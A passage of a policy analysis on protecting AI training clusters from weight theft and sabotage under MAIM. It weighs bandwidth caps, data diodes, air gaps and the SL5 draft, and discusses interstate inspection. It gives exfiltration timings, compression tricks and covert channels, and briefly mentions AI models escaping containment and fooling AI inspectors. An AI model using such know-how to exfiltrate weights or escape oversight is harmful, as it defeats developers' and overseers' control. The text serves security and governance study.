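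Access to a training cluster may also not last as long as access to Natanz did. Iran ran centrifuges of an obsolete design for years, so the attackers had time to study them. Even there, a change of suppliers could have disrupted the attack, because Stuxnet attacked only if it found enough motor-control devices from two particular manufacturers. Iran had bought these devices from several companies, and Albright and colleagues suggest that this could have kept Stuxnet from attacking part of the plant. AI developers change their software constantly and regularly install new generations of chips. An ordinary upgrade could disable an implant without the developer ever knowing it was there, and the state that planted it might keep relying on it.

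On a connected network, attackers can choose when to strike once they are in position. In 2025 Russian hackers destroyed data at a Ukrainian grain company two months after first breaking in, according to The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion*. They either needed that time to get into position or chose to take it. An air gap prevents attackers from giving the order directly. An order to sabotage an isolated cluster has to travel with a person or a physical delivery, and developers are likely to restrict both during the final stages of an important project.

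Stuxnet also shows that covert attacks make poor warnings. In December 2010, months after Stuxnet was discovered, *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, 2010) told the US Congress that the attack appeared to be aimed at Iran but that its actual target, "if any," was unknown. An attack meant to warn Iran to stop enriching uranium would have had to be much clearer.

Uncertainty can also help the saboteur. A developer can't prove that its isolated cluster is free of altered chips or disloyal engineers, and cautious leaders might hesitate to stake everything on a training run that a rival could have corrupted. But MAIM also needs the threatening state to be confident enough in its own methods to try covert sabotage before anything more violent, and the developer's doubts don't give it that confidence. Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that states find cyberattacks most attractive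 when deterrence is intact. If so, cyber sabotage may work best as a supplement to other deterrents, and an isolated cluster would make it even harder to rely on sabotage alone.

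## Network designs that block theft without blocking sabotage

Supporters of MAIM could accept better protection for weights if rival states could still sabotage a training run. An air gap doesn't suit that purpose because it hinders both theft and sabotage. A narrower design might exploit the fact that a thief has to move a lot of data out of the cluster, while a saboteur may need to send only a little in.

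Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and the developer stores each in one byte, for a total of 8 trillion bits. Suppose also that everything leaving the cluster passes through a link limited to 100 kilobits a second, about twice the speed of an old dial-up modem. A thief who controls the whole link would need 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years, to copy the model out, while a saboteur could send in a one-megabyte file at the same speed in 80 seconds.

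Slowing the incoming traffic as well doesn't fix this, because it would slow the developer's own software updates equally. To make the saboteur's megabyte take two and a half years to arrive, the developer would have to limit all incoming traffic to one bit every ten seconds.

An outbound cap, which limits how much data can leave a network in a given time, protects almost exclusively against theft. It works even if an intruder has taken over every computer inside, because the intruder can't send more than the link will carry. But it does nothing to stop that intruder from ruining the training run.

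### How long a theft would take

The figure of two and a half years applies to a thief who copies the weights as they are. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can compress them much further than a company normally would, because the thief, unlike the company, doesn't need the compressed weights to run efficiently. The thief can repair the damage from compression with extra training after the theft, which costs far less than training a new model.

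Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16-fold, to roughly one bit per parameter, with little loss of accuracy. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is less certain than testing a repaired model. Frontier models are larger still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treats about one bit per parameter as probably feasible, citing earlier work by two of the same researchers.

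Factors other than compression can also change the result. The cap may be looser than in the example, or the thief may find several links, each with its own limit. But the thief may control only part of the traffic on a link.

| Situation | Bits to copy | Speed available to the thief | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 trillion | 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |
| Weights compressed to one bit each | 1 trillion | 100 kilobits a second | 116 days |
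| Compressed weights, ten links | 1 trillion | 1 megabit a second | 12 days |
| Original weights, looser cap | 8 trillion | 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| Compressed weights, looser cap | 1 trillion | 10 megabits a second | 28 hours |
| Compressed weights, thief controls 1 percent of one link | 1 trillion | 1 kilobit a second | 32 years |

A cap of 10 megabits a second is slower than many home internet connections, but a thief who compresses the model could still copy it out in little more than a day. A developer that sets its cap based only on the uncompressed file size could greatly overestimate how long theft would take. The cap also has to apply to the total traffic leaving the building, because a strict limit on the main link achieves little if a forgotten connection for system logs has no limit.

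Slowing a theft also gives the developer time to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance were 1 percent, an illustrative figure, a thief would have about a 31 percent chance of finishing a 116-day theft undetected and an 89 percent chance of finishing a 12-day one. The two-and-a-half-year theft would succeed about once in 11,000 attempts. This kind of monitoring would have little chance of catching the saboteur's file before it got inside, though the developer might later notice that the training run was going badly.

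### Outbound caps as proposed

The most detailed public case for a cap on uploads is *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It starts from the observation that most secrets worth stealing are small, while model weights are enormous. A dissident's emails could leave through almost any connection, but a cap can keep a frontier model's weights from leaving, provided that the connection's legitimate traffic is small compared with the model.

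The cap is weakest when customers need more data from the cluster than the weights contain, because a cap high enough to serve them is also high enough for a thief to send out the weights. Redwood Research expects a developer's best model to produce, over its lifetime, no more than a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain. A company that expected much more use than that would usually do better to spend more on training. This argument is less convincing for cheaper models, which companies design to answer huge numbers of requests.

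Limiting outbound data is much easier for a training cluster with no outside customers. A limit of 100 kilobits a second lets out about four pages of plain text every second, which may be enough for a research team's results but is far too little for a popular chatbot.

Compressing the model's answers lets a developer set a stricter cap. In Redwood Research's design, an inner data center holds the weights and an outer one communicates with users. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. Since the weaker model can predict much of what the stronger one will write, the inner data center sends only the information needed to correct its predictions, and the outer one reconstructs the full answer.

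Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested several ways to compress model output. The group, which includes two Anthropic employees, found that asking a model to rewrite its answer briefly and then compressing the result reduced the answer to about 3 percent of its original size. As a rough example, 20 trillion tokens of plain text, at four characters each, come to 640 trillion bits, or 80 times the size of the trillion-parameter model. At 3 percent, they come to about 19 trillion bits, a little over twice the model's size. Even if the cap were just high enough to let this compressed text out within a year, a thief who took over the whole link could copy the uncompressed weights in about five months.

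The "10 bits" in the title refer to a more extreme method, in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about a problem and uses the answers to revise its own solution. Rinberg and colleagues report that this closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the models on easier tests. Most of that improvement didn't come from the large model, because the small model did nearly as well on most tests, and better on two, when it answered its own questions. The largest advantage from the large model's answers was about nine percentage points, on geometry problems.

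An intruder who can't copy a model may still be able to give it work and send out the answers. Redwood Research lists this kind of unmonitored use among the problems its proposal leaves unsolved, but considers it probably much less bad than losing the weights. A cap on outgoing data limits how much text an intruder can send out, but a weapon design or a summary of a research result could be short.

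The proposed building has thick walls, shielding against radio signals, and a single entrance for people, power and data. Guards search everyone who leaves. The outgoing cable physically can't carry data at high speed, and separate devices, some made by different manufacturing processes, count the data that passes through it. The developer can also regularly rearrange the weights in ways that don't affect the model's behavior, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. These measures would seriously hinder a thief, but most would hardly affect a saboteur working remotely.

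The proposal allows remote administration. The outgoing cable would carry a little traffic for ssh, a common program for controlling computers remotely, and staff could install software over the network. Redwood Research would add some precautions against hacking, but its upload limits are meant to burden ordinary digital access as little as possible. That access would be very useful for sabotage to an attacker with stolen administrator credentials.

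The proposal's author, who says he is not a security expert, thought there was about a 25 percent chance that limiting uploads could cheaply force thieves to defeat the building's physical security. He put the chance that it would be a useful line of defense without such a strong guarantee at about 60 percent.

### Outbound caps in use

In May 2025, along with its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic introduced a cap on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits "preliminary egress bandwidth controls." (The company's safety levels are separate from RAND's security levels.) If unusually heavy outbound traffic suggests that someone is copying a model, Anthropic's security systems can block the traffic.

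Anthropic didn't publish the limit, and wrote as if it was not yet low enough. It expected that "over time" the limits would make it very difficult to copy out a model before anyone noticed, even for attackers who had otherwise compromised its systems. A more immediate benefit was that setting limits forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

Anthropic designed this level of security against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and less sophisticated insiders, and explicitly excluded state attackers and employees working for a state. An outsider therefore can't take the 2025 cap as evidence that a developer can stop a state from stealing weights while remaining open to sabotage by that state.

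Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and called its bandwidth controls a step in that direction. A company that has already found and limited every outgoing flow of data has done much of the preparation for cutting those flows off.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration (2025)* recommends combining a cap with a rule that a server may send a message out only in reply to a request from outside. Malware on the server then can't send weights without such a request, so an accomplice has to keep making requests that the developer can trace to an account. The rule would also stop hidden malware from contacting its operator for instructions, but an accomplice could still put instructions in the requests.

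### Data diodes

A data diode restricts the direction of traffic rather than its volume. It is typically an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No software setting can reverse the flow, because the receiving end has no hardware for sending data.

Redwood Research suggests one-way cables for incoming data, though it doesn't know how easy they would be to build. A saboteur can still send something in over such a cable but gets no reply. Hackers ordinarily try a command, read the response and adjust the next command. Without responses, the saboteur has to write a program that works unattended on a system they may never have seen.

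The diode also blocks replies that the developer needs. A normal file transfer relies on the receiver to confirm that the data arrived intact, so a diode needs special software that sends extra data for correcting errors. If researchers work outside the cluster, somebody has to carry their results to them or the developer has to add an outgoing link. A slow link would still protect the weights, but it would restore some of the feedback that the diode had denied the saboteur.

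Pointing the diode outward suits a developer that worries mainly about sabotage. The cluster can send logs to a monitoring center, but nobody at the center can send commands back. However, attackers who have already got malicious software into the cluster can easily steal a model through a fast outward diode unless the developer caps outgoing data.

An inward diode with a slow outgoing link makes remote theft very slow but can still let in poisoned data or a malicious update, so it comes fairly close to protecting against theft without protecting against sabotage. Whether a saboteur could exploit this depends on what happens to the imports once they arrive.

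### The SL5 architecture

The draft SL5 standard surrounds a capped network with an air-gapped one, and the two boundaries stop different things.

External data first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Automated tools scan it for poisoned training data, prompts meant to make a model misbehave, and malicious code, including code written to fool an AI reviewer. Suspicious material goes into quarantine for human review, although Thiergart and colleagues allow a developer to review only a sample if there is too much. Their draft builds on US government controls that mention one-way hardware as an option, but it doesn't require staging areas to use it.

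Data that passes can enter the SL5 network, which has no connection to outside networks. Researchers write code and try out ideas there. The network can include offices as well as data centers, as long as each meets the physical security rules. AI systems can also write and run experiments there, in confined environments with few privileges, without a person fully reviewing the code first.

Encrypted links join the sites. At each end of a link, the developer installs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether such links can be secure over long distances against the most capable states.

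The weights stay in the weight enclaves. Training, fine-tuning, running the protected models and studying their internal workings all need direct access to the weights, so they take place there. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and enclaves at different sites can't connect directly to one another. Putting so much in one place may affect a rival's choice of target. Nobody can write and test code interactively in an enclave, and the chips check that the developer has signed a program before running it.

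Hardware at the edge of the enclave enforces the outbound cap. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to hold even if an attack goes unnoticed and other defenses fail. To stay within the limit, a developer could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or send out only summaries of results. The strongest model could also send short research plans for less capable models in the outer network to carry out.

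The draft leaves the specific cap as an open question and says developers should set it according to the model's size and the attackers they expect. Without a specific threshold, two enclaves that both follow the draft could offer very different protection, as the table of theft times shows. The draft also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs, and calls for other controls when they aren't.

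Any bandwidth cap that seriously hinders theft will also prevent sites from training one model together in the usual way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme for limiting distributed training in which groups of chips might need ten hours to exchange updates to a model, which may be slow enough to discourage training across them. If the updates were as large as the trillion-parameter model's weights, moving them in ten hours would require about 220 megabits a second, over 2,000 times the cap in the opening example. At that speed, a thief could also copy the weights in ten hours.

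Other open questions concern sabotage more directly. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how far sites should separate their power, cooling and fire suppression, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also haven't worked out how to provide backups for encryption devices that fail closed, meaning they cut the link when they malfunction instead of letting unencrypted data through.

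Some measures that protect a model against theft make it slightly easier to sabotage. Failing closed protects secrecy but reduces availability. With two devices in series at each end, an attacker can cut the link by disabling any one of the four. Chips that erase their secrets when they detect tampering, which the draft suggests as one possible response, create a similar problem. An insider who triggered the erasure would get no weights but might interrupt the training run.

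### Five degrees of isolation

The table compares five network designs for otherwise similar clusters. In the one-way design, data enters through a diode and people carry results out. The last design also puts the controls for power and cooling on a separate network with no outside connection. The entries are judgments, since nobody has tested the same attacks on all five.

| Design | Theft of weights | Covert sabotage | Overt cyberattack | Espionage |
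|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary connection | Possible remotely, perhaps within hours | Possible remotely, with feedback | Possible through the cluster or its utilities | Possible remotely |
| Outbound cap | Takes days to years, depending on the cap | Almost as easy as before | Almost as easy as before | Almost as easy as before, because reports are small |
| One-way import | Needs a person, a device or a hidden signal to get data out | Possible, but without feedback | Possible with a program that works unattended, or through the utilities | Difficult at the cluster, easier at offices and on phones |
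| Full air gap | Needs an insider or physical access | Needs an insider, altered equipment or corrupted imports | Difficult in the cluster, still possible through the utilities | Difficult at the cluster, easier at offices and on phones |
| Air gap with separate power and cooling controls | Same as full air gap | Slightly harder than with a full air gap | Needs inside access, or an attack on the outside power supply | Same as full air gap |

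Only the outbound cap makes theft much harder while doing almost nothing to prevent sabotage. It is also the only design whose protection depends so heavily on how low a limit is set. A cap of 10 megabits a second protects against theft little better than an ordinary connection, while a cap of 100 kilobits a second comes much closer to the protection of an air gap, at least for large models.

The cap barely hinders espionage compared with an ordinary connection. This helps MAIM, since a state has to see a dangerous project before it can threaten it, but it leaves a serious gap for the developer because a training method can leak over the same link.

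The last two designs differ only in how well they resist attacks on power and cooling, which don't help a thief. The draft SL5 standard does include one protection against theft through the power supply. It filters the supply so that an eavesdropper can't learn about the computations from changes in the current, but the filter wouldn't stop anyone from turning the electricity off.

### Where the two purposes overlap

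Relying on a cap alone would put a developer's weights at serious risk. The developer might set the cap too high or miss an outgoing link. An intruder could also collect the encryption keys and wait for somebody to move the weights on a disk, which will happen whenever the developer releases a model. Developers therefore add defenses that keep intruders away from the weights, and those defenses also stop saboteurs.

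Code signing is the clearest example of a control that blocks both theft and sabotage. If a thief inside an enclave tries to run a program that reads the weights and packs them for transport, or a saboteur tries to run one that quietly alters them, the chip rejects the program because it lacks a valid signature. A developer could in theory check programs only for ways to leak data and sign any that passed, but it would then knowingly run code that might ruin its own model.

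Screening imports protects more against sabotage than theft, because it is mainly meant to catch poisoned training data, which seldom helps a thief. But Thiergart and colleagues also want it to catch attacks that trick AI systems into weakening security or releasing a protected model. As developers give AI systems more of their security work, a poisoned document could help someone steal weights, so even developers concerned only about theft have a growing reason to screen imports.

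Inference verification, which checks that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights, can help protect against both theft and sabotage. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes it as a way to expose weights hidden in ordinary-looking answers. The same check could reveal that someone had tampered with the model. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that ran on its production systems, and said the prototype's original aim was to ensure that nobody had altered its models' output. While developing it, the company began signing all internal inference traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

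Anthropic addresses theft and sabotage together. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, defines security as "preventing theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models." Anthropic wants comprehensive records of its critical development work by January 2027 and plans to have AI search them for suspicious behavior by employees, outside attackers or its own models. A foreign agent trying to spoil a training run would have to avoid the same monitoring as one trying to copy the trained model.

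Anthropic has also moved closer to isolating its networks. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October, it reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, and that it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes lacked matching physical security, so they are better evidence of how people could work behind an air gap than of whether one would stop a state attacker.

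The draft SL5 standard applies different building rules to developers that worry about sabotage as well as stolen weights, though Thiergart and colleagues don't list which measures belong to each case. They group sabotage with the theft of algorithmic secrets and with AI systems acting on their own, so a developer that adopts the rules to protect its training methods also gets the standard's protections against sabotage.

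Containment adds to the overlap because it requires stricter separation than a bandwidth cap sized to stop weight theft. After the escapes of 2026, a developer would have trouble justifying a live connection to its most capable models by arguing that the connection is too slow for stealing weights.

### Insiders and the separation that remains

A cap on outbound bandwidth makes the greatest difference after an intruder has taken over the cluster remotely. The intruder can stop or corrupt the training run within minutes but may need months or years to copy the model. If the cap is strict and covers every link, theft remains much slower than sabotage even when the developer fails to keep intruders out.

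The difference between protection against theft and protection against sabotage largely disappears when the attacker is someone in the building. An engineer with the right access can carry out a disk or alter a training run, and the cap on outbound network traffic prevents neither. To stop only the theft, the developer could search people on their way out but not on their way in, and encrypt the weights so that no single employee could read them. It would have to avoid closer supervision, because that would hinder saboteurs too.

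Two-person approval works the same way. Anthropic requires a second person to approve an employee's request for access to weights, and the approval expires automatically. The company introduced the rule to prevent theft, but an employee who wants to corrupt stored weights would also need access to them. A developer could apply the rule only to reading weights, but one that wants its model to work has good reason to apply it to changing them too.

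Covert sabotage therefore remains possible mainly in networks that rely only on a cap, and developers have good reasons to add further protections. A company that follows the SL5 draft closes most of the remote routes a saboteur would use, even if it never considers foreign sabotage. It could leave some of these routes open on purpose, but criminals and its own models could also use any flaw it left for a foreign intelligence agency.

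It is easier to block theft without also blocking overt attacks on power and cooling. A developer could put its weights behind a full air gap and leave the cooling system's controls on an ordinary network. A rival could then halt the cluster without gaining any access to the weights. Few developers would like this, because an outage costs money whatever causes it, and many will install backup power to keep their chips running. But preventing theft doesn't require them to protect the cooling controls as carefully as the weights.

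The attacks that strong protection against theft most easily leaves possible are visible ones, which a victim is more likely to trace and respond to. This is a problem for MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues would have states first try to quietly corrupt a training run, which depends on the access that a careful developer has most reason to remove.

Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that governments could also agree to build in a way to interfere. For example, a wire could carry a single stop signal into the cluster, and nothing out, to trigger equipment that cuts the power. The wire would not help a thief, and it would work alongside a cap or an otherwise complete air gap. But it would allow only an open shutdown, not covert sabotage, and the cluster's owner could disconnect the wire as soon as it decided to race.

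## Declaring and inspecting a cluster's network

A government that isolates its training cluster only to stop theft has good reason to tell its rivals so. But isolation makes the rivals harder to convince, because their intelligence agencies can no longer look inside the cluster to see what the developer is training.

### What a rival can no longer see

Satellites would still show an air-gapped cluster's building, and a foreign agency could still estimate its power use and how many chips the developer had bought. The agency would lose access to any training logs, test results or code it had been reading over the network. How much else it lost would depend on whether the developer isolated only the chips or also the researchers' offices, as the draft SL5 standard allows.

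In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would struggle to judge one another's progress even without these barriers. MAIM relies mainly on watching computing power, chips and data centers, but Arnold thinks new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models, partly because of better algorithms. An air gap leaves visible the outward signs that Arnold considers unreliable, but hides much of the other information he wants agencies to track.

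A government that sees too little of a rival's AI work can imagine a threat or miss a real one. In one of Arnold's examples, the US notices China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence and sabotages the project. In another, American spies miss a powerful new architecture and China gets superintelligence first. Since missing a real threat could be fatal, a frightened government might attack before it had good evidence.

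Hendrycks and Khoja blame such mistakes on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They may be right about the cause, but isolation would still make the mistakes more likely.

A developer can't easily shut out thieves while letting observers in because, as Arnold points out, spying on a rival's progress differs little from stealing the secrets behind it. An agency that can read a training log well enough to judge the project can probably also learn something about how to copy it. The middle level of security that Barnett and Scher describe has the same problem.

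Barnett and Scher also suggest that countries could agree to monitor each other's AI projects. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, members flew reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory to gain confidence about military activities. Under a similar agreement for data centers, a developer could keep spies out while its government gave rivals some of the information those spies would have sought.

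### A hypothetical declaration

Suppose the US agrees to declare the network of one training cluster to China. The developer has a trillion-parameter model there and says it isolated the cluster to keep the model from being stolen. The entries in the table are invented examples of what the US might declare.

| Crossing | Declared direction and capacity | What an inspector could check | What would stay unknown |
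|---|---|---|---|
| Data and software line | In only, 10 gigabits a second | That the fiber has only a transmitter outside and only a receiver inside | What the developer imports and how well it screens it |
| Results line | Out only, 100 kilobits a second | The hardware limit and the amount of data sent during a test | What the messages mean, and whether a hidden line exists |
| Loading dock | Chips and servers in, destroyed scrap out | Deliveries during the visit and a sample of the equipment | Whether somebody altered a chip before delivery |
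| Staff entrance | 300 people a day, in and out | How guards search people as they leave | What people remember, and whom they work for |
| Release route | Finished weights out on encrypted disks, with two couriers, to a named data center that serves customers | The number of disks and where they go | Whether the developer keeps a better model inside |
| Power and cooling controls | Both directions, over an ordinary internet connection | That outside commands reach the pumps and switches | Whether staff have spare controls or could run the equipment by hand |

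These capacities would suit a developer worried about theft. A petabyte of training data could arrive in about nine days, but a thief would need months to copy the model out over the results line, even after compressing it. But a state making a bid for dominance could use the same network.

Inspectors usually look for hidden ways out of a facility. Under MAIM, China's inspectors would also have to look for hidden defenses. A saboteur can use the data line only if poisoned data or malicious software can get past the developer's screening and code signing. To find out whether they can, the inspectors would have to learn enough about those controls to defeat them, and the US would surely refuse to allow that.

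Watching the release route would also miss the most capable model of a state that wanted dominance, because that state would keep the model in the cluster. China could watch the disks travel to the customer-facing data center, and even pay to use the model that ran there, without learning that a more capable one existed.

The power and cooling controls are probably the best evidence of motive in the declaration. Protecting them does little to stop theft, but a state preparing for breakout would want them protected. If inspectors found exposed controls, little backup power and no bunker, they could reasonably conclude that the developer had passed up defenses such a state would want. They would have to keep checking, because the developer could add most of these defenses later.

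China would also want to send its own inspectors, because it has no reason to take a company's word that its buildings are secure. Whether a company can vouch for its own buildings is an open question even for Americans. The draft SL5 standard lets a company's own security staff certify that its secure buildings meet the rules, but *Open Questions*, which accompanies the draft, asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification.

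### Human inspectors

Inspection by people is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Arms control offers plenty of precedent. Verification of START I, a nuclear arms reduction treaty, included hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The same proposal says large AI data centers should be easy to find because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

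Getting permission to go inside has often been harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its inspection model. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. AI developers would have similar fears, as their secrets might include how to build the next model.

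Managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see, is meant to ease such fears. For example, inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. They could also trace cables without looking at a screen. Governments could start doing this now. Brundage and colleagues proposed a much more demanding audit, which would add destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to catch deception. They say it is not yet feasible, as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

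Inspectors can also talk to people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six approaches to verification: interviews, whistleblower programs, national intelligence, features built into chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The approaches that rely on people need the least preparation. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress.

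### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version in which a device at the edge of the cluster turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data but would change if the data did. The rival receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the rival picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to put the matching data into a secure facility where both sides' equipment can check it.

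Random checks can catch misreporting even when few records are false. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record. The owner might also hide messages in the timing of packets or in rarely used parts of their headers, so the device sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those parts with random numbers. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because both contribute to the random numbers and simple glass splitters let each see what the other's equipment sends.

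Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. Commercial equipment already does similar jobs at high speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so the gap is less alarming than it sounds.

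A working device could still miss data that an owner hides in an AI model's answers, because the answers vary slightly in ways an auditor can't fully reproduce. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity, about 40 megabits a second could get out unnoticed, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More exact methods of rerunning the model should reduce this leak. An isolated training cluster with no customers would have far fewer answers to hide data in.

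### Checking what the chips compute

A tap at the edge of the cluster can't show what happens inside. A developer could train a forbidden model for months while sending out almost no data, so a rival would also want to check the workload, meaning the computations the chips perform.

Inspectors could start with indirect signs such as power draw and network activity. An owner could normally fake these, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a way to make that harder. The owner would run its usual, permitted workloads while an inspector with temporary access to the code confirmed what they were and recorded the readings as a baseline. The owner would then have to keep its ordinary work close to that baseline and explain any departure.

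A more direct check is to repeat a sample of the recorded work and compare the results. This is easier for inference (running a finished model) than for training. According to the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips doing inference. Training ties many more chips together, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or intercept the extremely fast connections inside it. Proving from such traffic that a cluster ran only the workload its owner claimed is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

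Chips could also sign a record of the computations they run. This would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that security features in current or next-generation chips are robust enough. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

### AI inspectors

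Hendrycks and Khoja include AI-assisted inspections of data centers among the measures that could eventually supplement espionage. These inspections are appealing because they can protect confidential information. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both countries can examine a program in advance to make sure it keeps and sends only what they agreed.

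In the working draft, software of this kind, called "inspector agents", runs in an isolated environment inside the owner's facility and checks the sampled records for forbidden work. Each side runs the check on hardware it trusts, and nothing is released unless the verdicts match. Normally the rival would learn only that the sample had passed. The rival could also recheck old records later with better software, so a cheat would have to fool inspection methods that didn't exist yet.

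Lawfare's argument works better for an ordinary program than for an AI inspector. People can read a short program line by line, but nobody can be sure how a large model will behave by examining its weights. The owner might also write its records in a way that misleads the model.

Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AISI has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, using protections built into existing chips. These organizations were cooperating, which is a very different situation from China and the US checking each other's most valuable projects. AI inspectors for that purpose exist only as proposals.

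*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need specialized monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides had verified. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, researchers in the field have mostly agreed on a first version of a verification system. It combines devices added to existing data centers with a separate verification cluster that can send out very little data. The post leaves the details to later publications.

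### After the inspectors leave

The US could unplug the data line the day after China's inspectors went home. If the inspectors came every 90 days on known dates, the developer could start and finish a six-week project between visits. Surprise visits would help, but if they came at random, four times a year on average, the chance of one during those six weeks would be only about 37 percent.

A permanent sensor on the line could reveal a disconnection almost immediately, but China would already have lost the line and would still have to work out why. In 2026, OpenAI cut connections because of what its own models had done, and China might struggle to tell a cutoff like that from a broken receiver. The working draft recommends learning the usual causes of false alarms before relying on such a system, and agreeing in advance how to investigate.

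The draft also assumes that cheaters want to stay hidden, in which case even a moderate chance of exposure can deter them, because they have to evade every check. This assumption is reasonable for a state that wants the agreement to continue. But if an investigation will take more than five weeks, a state six weeks from a decisive advantage may not care if China finds out in the first week.

### A map for attackers

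An attacker could also learn from the declaration which controls are reachable from the internet and how the weights are moved. Supporters of MAIM may want China to have some of this information, but if the declaration leaked, criminals and other states would have it too. The release route is especially sensitive because a thief could use it to find the weights outside the isolated network.

The US could limit the damage by giving China a hash of each entry in the declaration, with random characters added to the entry before hashing so that nobody could identify it by guessing. At each visit, the inspectors would choose a few entries to see in full. The US couldn't change an entry afterwards without changing its hash, and one leak would expose only part of the map. But China would know less about the network at any given time, and after enough visits it would still have most of the map.

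### A path through the gap

Monitoring equipment has to report to somebody, so installing it opens a connection through the air gap. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* identifies several ways malicious equipment might send out secrets, including through its own reporting cable, hidden signals and dishonest inspectors.

The connection can be very slow. If a device sent one 256-bit hash a second, a thief who controlled it would need about 124 years to copy even the compressed trillion-parameter model. But a ten-kilobyte description of a training method could leak in about five minutes. The owner can guard against this by calculating the same hashes and comparing them with those the device sends. A device could still leak one bit at a time by deliberately producing errors, so the two sides would have to agree on how many errors to tolerate.

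An owner that fears sabotage is harder to reassure. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose sits in the path of the traffic and retransmits every packet, so somebody who corrupted it might be able to delay the cluster's communications. Their design also sets no limit on hidden messages entering the cluster, which a saboteur could use to give instructions to malware inside. They leave this problem for later work because they mainly want to stop an owner from smuggling results out.

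Electronics that both sides trust might solve some of this, but nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build them and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The newer AI proposals therefore rely on parts that both sides can inspect, such as glass splitters, and have each side check the other's results. These proposals still need guards and inspections, and specialists haven't yet tried to break a complete system.

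### A flaw that anyone can fix

A US promise not to repair a particular software flaw, so that Chinese hackers keep a way in, would do almost nothing to reassure China. A developer can fix many flaws in minutes, or put a filter in front of the vulnerable program, which inspectors could miss if they checked only the software version. The surest test would be for China to attack the cluster, but the developer could then watch how the attack worked and block it next time.

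The developer might also have to fix the flaw for reasons unrelated to China, for example if criminals found it or one of the developer's own models used it to escape. If China instead kept a flaw secret, the US couldn't deliberately repair it, but it also couldn't promise to leave it in place, and a routine update might still remove it.

Physical exposure lasts longer, since a bunker takes years to build and satellites may notice the digging. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Such a ban would leave clusters open mainly to overt attack, so it wouldn't replace the covert options at the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder. The US could also install a purpose-built shutdown mechanism, which inspectors could test more easily than a software flaw. But the US could disconnect that too.

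### Checking the layout or the workload

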